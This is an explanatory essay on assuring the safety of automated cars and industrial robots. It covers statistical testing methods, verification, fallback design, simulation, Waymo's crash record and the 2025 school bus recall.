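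The guarantee requires the new measurement and the 999 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. It also holds only on average over all measurements. If the robot partly hides the worker's arm in 5% of them, the method could give a wrong range in 20% of those cases and still meet the 99% target overall. At ten measurements a second, a 1% error rate means 360 wrong ranges an hour. For an error rate of one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration measurements. The method also provides a range only for a worker whom the network has detected.

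Distribution shift breaks the assumption. For example, new gloves or different lighting may produce larger errors than any in the calibration data. Feedback can also break it, even if the workplace stays the same. When the robot starts using the ranges to set its speed, workers may stand closer or reach in at different moments, so the camera records scenes that used to be rare. Successive images are also related, so wrong ranges may occur in several images in a row, as missed detections do.

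Some versions of the method widen the range after each error, which can keep the long-run error rate near the target. But they need the true distance soon afterwards, which a working robot may be unable to measure. They also widen the range only after an error, when the worker may already be hurt.

### What neural network verification can prove

Verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any given set of units that output zero, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, so the software has to rule out most of them in large groups.

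In 2017, a program called Reluplex proved safety properties of neural networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 units, about 13,000 weights and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. For most of the networks, Reluplex proved that they would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Later programs can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something much narrower, that small changes to the pixels of one particular image do not change its label.

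According to Bansal and colleagues, verification still takes too much computation for the large networks in modern driving systems. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion parameters. Faster verification software would not solve the whole problem, because there is no complete specification to check a pedestrian detector against. For now, verification is more useful for small networks with a few numerical inputs. Nesti and colleagues, for example, recommend certifying any network that a Simplex monitor uses to estimate the recoverable region.

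### The cost of caution

More pessimistic assumptions make most of these safeguards safer, but the machine then does less useful work. In the RSS example, if cars are 4.5 m long and keep the minimum distance of 51.6 m, about 1,900 an hour can use a motorway lane. If each car had to allow for the one ahead stopping instantly, the number would fall to about 960. Other drivers would probably also move into the longer gaps, forcing the automated car to slow down again.

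A cautious safeguard can also create danger. A car that brakes for every object near its lane is more likely to be hit from behind, and a backup that takes over frequently has to be good at driving as well as stopping. Engineers therefore need to measure how often a safeguard intervenes and how often it does so needlessly. *Synergistic Simplex* is useful here because it reports completed routes as well as collisions.

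### When stopping is not safe

A safeguard also needs a safe state to reach, which in most of the examples so far is a standstill. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, a standstill is a valid fallback only if the machine and the people around it remain safe afterwards.

On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, and may not see the car in time if it is around a bend. The hard shoulder is safer, but if the next place to pull in is 500 m away, the car has to steer, brake and detect other traffic for 33 seconds at 15 m/s to reach it. If the main perception system has failed, the backup needs enough perception of its own to do this, so it is no longer very simple.

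At a level crossing, stopping on the track may be the worst choice. A train travelling at 40 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 800 m to stop, while a 5 m car moving at 5 m/s can clear a 12 m crossing in 3.4 seconds. If a fault occurs while the car is on the track, the backup should therefore normally keep driving. It can do that only if there is room on the far side, so the car has to check for room before it enters, and the monitor needs different rules before the crossing and on it.

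A robot arm that has pinned a worker's hand against a bench presents a similar problem. If the arm stops and locks its brakes, it may keep pressing on the hand. If it releases the brakes, gravity may pull the arm down and increase the force. Backing away the way it came could free the hand, but it could also drag the hand along or hit a second person who has moved into the path. The right response depends on the arm's position, its load and the direction of the force, so integrators have to work it out for each place where the arm could trap someone. They also need to give workers a way to free a trapped person manually, since the robot's sensors may not detect that anyone is trapped.

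## How much testing is enough?

Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile and every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of such a clean record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. At the rate where its probability is only 5%, e^(−λn) = 0.05, and so

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

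If no event occurs in n units of exposure, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n, whether the units are miles, hours or attempts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a car with a rate above the limit would pass the test, by having no events, less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses the same formula to work out how far a test car must drive, but does not set the confidence level. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

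### Miles for a car, hours for a robot

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles automated cars would need to drive to prove their reliability. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

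Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

PL d allows a robot safety function at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that a function meets this limit, the rule requires three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot cell, or 3.4 years for a hundred identical cells.

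For a neural network that detects people, counting encounters makes more sense than counting hours. Zhao notes that engineers state a failure rate for systems that work continuously and a probability of failure per demand for systems that respond to demands. In the earlier example of a worker reaching into the robot's path, the PL d limit came to one miss in 60 million reaches, so the test needs 180 million reaches without a miss. A test rig with a dummy arm could produce them quickly, but if the reaches were nearly identical, the rig would be repeating nearly the same test.

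### When failures occur

After k events, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer. The table applies this to the American death rate.

| Deaths during the test | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Suppose a company plans a test of 275 million miles, has one death and then extends the test to 435 million. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say that a failed test has to start again.

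Sequential tests avoid the restart by setting in advance a stopping rule for every possible number of failures, but they seldom shorten the test for a car that has no failures. Betschinske and colleagues find that, at 99% confidence, a sequential test can shorten it only if the test also has about a 92% or greater chance of rejecting a car that meets a stricter target.

The zero-failure test also rejects many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. For an 80% chance, its death rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the human rate.

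### New software and new roads

All these figures assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Under a strict reading, each software update resets the mileage count to zero, and no company can drive 275 million miles between updates. Developers therefore replay recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues accept replay in place of a new road test if the developers have validated the replay and changed only software. A new camera, or even a new mounting position, can alter what the detector receives. Replay is also an open-loop test, so it cannot show how traffic would react to the new version.

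A larger operating area causes a similar problem, because the upper limit applies to the mix of roads and weather in which the fleet drove. If only 5% of 275 million miles driven without a death were in snow, the upper limit for snow is about 22 deaths per 100 million miles, twenty times the overall limit. A company that expands to a snowy city cannot rely on the overall limit.

Conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to carry earlier evidence forward. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets an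 engineering goal ε, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system. The assessor also gives a floor below which no car's rate could fall. Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose the goal is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets this goal needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as the rule of three gives. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test driving.

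The saving therefore comes from the prior, and it is a very strong claim to start with 90% confidence that a new car is a hundred times as safe as a human driver. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the method's developers, argues that some initial confidence is justified because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, but it acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

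A single death greatly increases the mileage this method requires. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the ordinary formula requires 1.15 billion miles with one death, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. In the conservative method's worst case, a car that meets the goal has almost no chance of killing anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car being tested does not meet it.

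For a new version or a new city, the assessor also states a confidence φ that the death rate will be no higher than before. The table assumes the old version has already driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more test miles than the old one did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding goal but has only weaker, indirect evidence for the new one. Even 1% doubt adds 19 million miles of testing, so a company that updates its software every few weeks needs very good evidence that each update does no harm.

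The method assumes that the risk per mile is constant and that miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the second assumption. The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. The paper finds that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

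### Choosing the situations to test

Instead of waiting for dangerous situations, testers can create them. In scenario-based testing, they start with a description such as "a car cuts in", set ranges for the speeds and distances, and run particular combinations in a simulator, on a closed track or on the road. They can turn the results into an overall failure probability with

P(failure) = Σ wᵢfᵢ

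where wᵢ is the share of real driving situations that belong to scenario type i, and fᵢ is the probability that the car fails in one of them. A type that nobody listed adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that current practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing. Testers often measure coverage, such as the share of listed scenario types they have tried, but even full coverage does not show how much risk remains.

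Scenario testing does not always find the important faults faster, either. Suppose testers run ten tests on each of 100 scenario types, and the car has a fault in only one type. On average, 1,000 random tests would include that type once if it makes up 0.1% of real driving situations, and 50 times if it makes up 5%. Scenario testing is better in the first case and random testing in the second. Faults also differ in importance. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing many of them would barely improve reliability.

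*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A large share of the tests should therefore cover ordinary driving.

### Making crashes more frequent

Random simulation is inefficient for rare events. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the event. Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. The tester draws each situation x from an altered distribution q(x) instead of the natural one P(x), and counts each crash with the weight

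w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs on one real trip in 100,000, and the tester puts one in every tenth simulated trip. Each crash that follows a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001. If 10,000 simulated trips produce 100 such crashes, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one crash per million trips. If the tester simulated cut-ins at their real frequency, it would take about 100 million trips to see 100 crashes.

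A poor choice of q can make the estimate unreliable. If q makes some type of crash rarer than it is in reality, the simulation may never produce one, and the estimate will then be too low. If one does appear, its weight may be so large that it dominates the result. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) warns that the variance can be infinite, and that competing methods often become unstable when many variables describe the situation. Traffic involves many variables because each nearby vehicle adds several.

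Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose when the simulated cars around the vehicle being tested should do something dangerous. Most moments in traffic contain no useful information about crashes, so they trained the network only on the critical ones, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The surrounding cars drove normally most of the time, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for the dangerous manoeuvres.

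On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests of 400 metres each with natural traffic. With the trained traffic, it took about 91,000 on average, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Across their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They call the estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic. If real drivers cut in more aggressively than the simulated ones, both methods will underestimate the crash rate.

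Several members of that team have since proposed a test for outside assessors based on the method. Liu and colleagues combine the method with a set of fixed scenarios, similar to a human driving test. Neither part requires access to the car's software.

Others use learned attacks only to find failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for automated lorries by adding errors to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three shows only that the collision rate in this scenario is below 0.15%. A method based on reinforcement learning caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, but the collisions tended to follow a single pattern. A method based on a diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300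 runs, but these were more varied and involved more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the lorry could not have braked hard enough. The other five were the planner's fault, so engineers can fix them. None of these percentages estimates how often the lorry would crash on a road.

### Can a simulator be trusted?

One way to check a simulator is to run similar scenarios on the road and in simulation and compare the results. In a worked example by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. To pass, the simulator needs 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes.

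This check works for near misses but not for rare crashes. If 500 road scenarios contain no crash, a simulator in which crashes are impossible will match that result, even though the real crash rate could be as high as 0.6%. The two rates can also be similar when the failures differ, for example if the real car brakes late for cyclists and the simulated one brakes late for lorries. Zhao and colleagues therefore want testers to combine the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physics and how its developers built it.

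Sensors are especially hard to simulate. Betschinske and colleagues say that models of sensors, vehicles and their surroundings are not yet accurate enough for simulation to replace road tests, and that small errors can change the results considerably. Many tests avoid the problem by giving the planner a list of objects. Warner and colleagues, for example, changed the other vehicle's position directly. This is a reasonable way to test a planner, but it leaves out the detector. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual traffic. Virtual cars reflect no light or laser pulses, so such a test shows little about how the car's sensors would perceive real traffic.

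Learned world models, a newer approach, generate sensor data from patterns in recordings, so engineers do not have to model every surface by hand. In 2025 Wayve introduced GAIA-2, which generates video for several cameras, and in 2026 Waymo introduced a world model that generates camera and lidar data. Such models can produce many variations of a recorded scene, but realistic images do not prove that the physics or the frequency of events is right. The models are likely to be least reliable for events that are rare in their recordings, which are often the ones testers most want to see. If the developer trains the driving network on the same recordings, it may have the same gaps as the world model.

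A simulator cannot show a hazard that is missing from its model or data. The lidar detector described earlier lost a distant car, probably because black surfaces absorb laser light. That failure would never occur in a simulator that gives every surface the same reflectivity. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper limit at 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, but that limit would not apply to real roads, where cars differ in reflectivity. Driving on real roads can reveal such omissions, and Betschinske and colleagues found no method that can fully replace it.

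### Releasing before the proof is complete

If nobody can prove a low death rate before release, companies can release cars in stages and monitor the results. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that adapt as evidence accumulates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes Bishop and colleagues' argument that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage.

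A simpler calculation shows why the size of each stage matters. If an assessor starts with a flat prior, treating all rates as equally likely, the probability that a fleet with n event-free miles will drive another m miles without an event is

n/(n + m)

After ten million miles without a serious crash, the fleet has a 91% chance of driving one million more without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another ten million. Stronger prior evidence would improve these odds.

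Opponents of staged release argue that it makes the public part of the experiment. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and other drivers have not chosen to take part, yet they bear some of the risk while the company gains data and revenue. Supporters reply that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, so delay also leads to deaths. That is true only if the automated cars are safer than human drivers, which the test is supposed to establish.

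Staged release is easier to defend when the stages are small. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause about 30 deaths in 275 million miles, but only 0.1 on average in a first stage of one million. Injuries and minor crashes also give earlier warning than deaths do, although a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate. The objection to staged release is strongest when a company expands faster than its evidence justifies, or counts miles from old software as if the current version had driven them. Waymo's fleet has passed 200 million driverless miles, so the distance that looked impossible in 2016 is now achievable, but the fleet drove those miles in public traffic and with more than one version of the software.

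In a factory, there is much less reason to put people at risk during testing. An integrator can use a certified scanner to stop the robot while recording what the neural network would have done. This tests the network on millions of real reaches by workers whose safety doesn't depend on it. However, people may move differently once the network lets the robot run faster near them, and the recordings don't test the network on those movements.

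## What does the accident record show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. The rates below are per million miles.

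| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The rate of 0.01 corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. A count this small could easily have been higher or lower by chance. Its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The result for injury crashes is based on many more events, about 183 compared with an expected 1,024.

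### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo limits each county's police crash records and mileage data to passenger vehicles on surface streets, so the comparison leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The per-vehicle rate is the right one to compare with a Waymo that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles. The choice changes the benchmark substantially, since the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

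The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would be 74% instead of 82%. The true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

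Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes that benchmark slightly too low. But it counts one of its own crashes as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by the time of publication. Serious crashes are so few that a handful of unknown cases would matter, since three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The confidence intervals account only for chance, not for problems of this kind.

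### Why rear-end crashes improved least

The next table gives the number of injury crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected from the benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |

The intersection result has been stable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) also reports a 96% reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

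Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The likely reason, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead much more easily than it can avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it.

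The car in front can still contribute to a rear-end crash by braking needlessly. Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers do, so they probably don't often provoke them in this way. Smoother braking might still prevent some of the remaining 88.

### How many people have died?

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in the category "serious injury or worse", which contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal under Waymo's counting rules. Those rules exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked.

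At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had caused none, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If they had caused three, the limit would be 2.9. So the data cannot yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, even if they do. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes country roads and freeways.

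Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would avoid many crashes that human drivers cause, but the simulation cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

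Even a full count of crashes would need interpretation. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash happened after the period covered by Waymo's data and outside the five cities in that data.

### Criticisms and outside studies

According to Quartz, critics object that Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are rare. Waymo replies that it uses crash reports filed with the government, publishes the data behind each figure and has had its methods peer-reviewed.

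The best answer to the first objection is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh and his colleagues read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

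The results varied by city. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 35% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 76% fewer in Phoenix. In Austin they had 4% more, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure covers about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had only about two crashes at the overall rate. The human data may explain part of the San Francisco result because, according to Waymo's release notes (2025), California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer. Missing records cannot fully explain the result, because Los Angeles is also in California and had a much larger reduction.

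The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but it depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies. It covers less than a fifth of Waymo's current total mileage, and most of the later miles were driven by newer software.

Insurance claims provide another check, and liability claims depend partly on who was responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million miles. It reports reductions of 88% in property-damage claims and 92% in bodily-injury claims relative to the human benchmark. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars in the human benchmark explains little of Waymo's advantage.

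Empty cars explain more of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes. A human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt, but a Waymo between trips is empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes across all US operators involved an empty vehicle. In the severity comparison, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell, by 82%.

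The benchmark comes from the same five cities as Waymo's data, which limits how much the choice of cities can inflate the result. None of these cities has much snow, so the result may not apply to places that do. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Even so, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets.

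### Other fleets

IIHS also classed 50 crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies as serious enough to report. These counts can't be used to rank the companies, because only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate crash rates. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standard mileage reports from every company.

An earlier comparison used mileage that companies reported to California. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco than for Waymo's. Waymo had driven about one million miles and Cruise about 750,000, enough to compare minor crashes but not serious injuries.

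Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. Such ratios can include every operator, but a fleet that crashed ten times as often in the same proportions would have the same ratios.

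The federal files are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and only one from all other companies. The companies' crash descriptions can mislead too. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. The model chose the automated vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it had struck the other vehicle.

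Most Teslas using automated driving have a supervising driver, so their crash figures reflect the car and the driver together. Fleets in China fall outside the US reporting system. Comparing these fleets with Waymo would require their driverless mileage, a list of their crashes under a common definition and a benchmark for local drivers. A company's total mileage or its own statement that it has had no major accidents is not enough.

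### Failures at different points of the loop

Crash rates also do not show why a system failed. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to EV Design & Manufacturing, the system struggled to identify her, did not predict that she would cross, and then failed to take the right evasive action.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here the car needed to detect that someone was underneath it. TechYes (2023) reports that Cruise paused operations nationwide and faced fines for allegedly withholding video from regulators, which illustrates how much the accident record depends on what companies disclose.

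### The school bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had been harmless, but the new release altered its input by changing how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could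 then drive on.

Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of no collisions linked to the behaviour and 12 citations, all before the work was complete. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 illegal passes (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, saying it believed the correction was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software.

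The incidents continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

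### How could Waymo prove that the fix worked?

One later incident had a different cause from the recalled defect. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Even a fully effective November correction would not have prevented this incident. A company therefore has to show both that it removed the original cause and that its cars no longer pass school buses with active signals, whatever the cause.

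NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the correction does not show whether the correction helped, because the period after it was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the correction on 17 November, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the correction and the query. Suppose the cars met equally many buses each week. For every nine incidents before the correction, there would be about eleven after it if it prevented 70% of incidents, and 36 if it had no effect. The total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Even a 70% reduction would be disappointing, since the recall was meant to end the behaviour.

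Waymo's statement has the opposite weakness. In January, its safety chief said that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). Suppose the figure is 2,000 and 20 school weeks have passed since March. If none of those 40,000 encounters led to a citation, the rule of three would put the upper limit on cited passes at about one in 13,000 encounters. Many buses have no camera, so if only one illegal pass in ten leads to a citation, the limit on illegal passes is about one in 1,300. Waymo has also changed its software since November 2025, so a clean record since March might be due to a later change.

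Better evidence would be the number of illegal passes per encounter, taken from the cars' logs before and after each software release and sorted by cause. Waymo could replay recorded encounters through the new software to check that the car stays stopped, but this would not test new kinds of encounters or wrong answers from remote assistants. Waymo would also need to repeat its school bus tests after changing seemingly unrelated parts of the software, because a new prediction method caused the original problem.

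Until such evidence exists, a company can restrict where or when its cars drive. Waymo did this in a 2026 recall of software that could let cars drive into floodwater on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. Keeping cars away from school bus routes at certain hours would have been a similar measure, though it would have reduced service somewhat.

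A fleet can have a low injury rate and still repeat the same dangerous mistake. The school bus problem, for example, would not have shown up in the crash statistics, because no collisions had occurred by the time of the recall.

### What robot injury records contain

Even a basic accident rate is not available for robots. Workplace injury records usually give the employer, the date, the injury and a few sentences on what happened. In the United States, for example, employers must report work-related amputations and hospital admissions to the safety authority. A report may describe a robot crushing a worker's hand during maintenance, but it generally does not record which sensor should have stopped the robot or whether a neural network processed its data.

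Public registers have other gaps. The Machine Record lists incidents involving commercial robots, including driverless cars. Its entry on the school bus query, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, relies on press reports. A register that depends on the press will include more incidents on public streets than inside factories, where few outsiders see them.

The larger problem is that injury records lack the data needed to calculate an injury rate for learned safety functions. Researchers would need to know how many robots use these functions, how many hours people spend within reach of them and which software each robot runs. In addition, few robots rely on a learned component to protect people.

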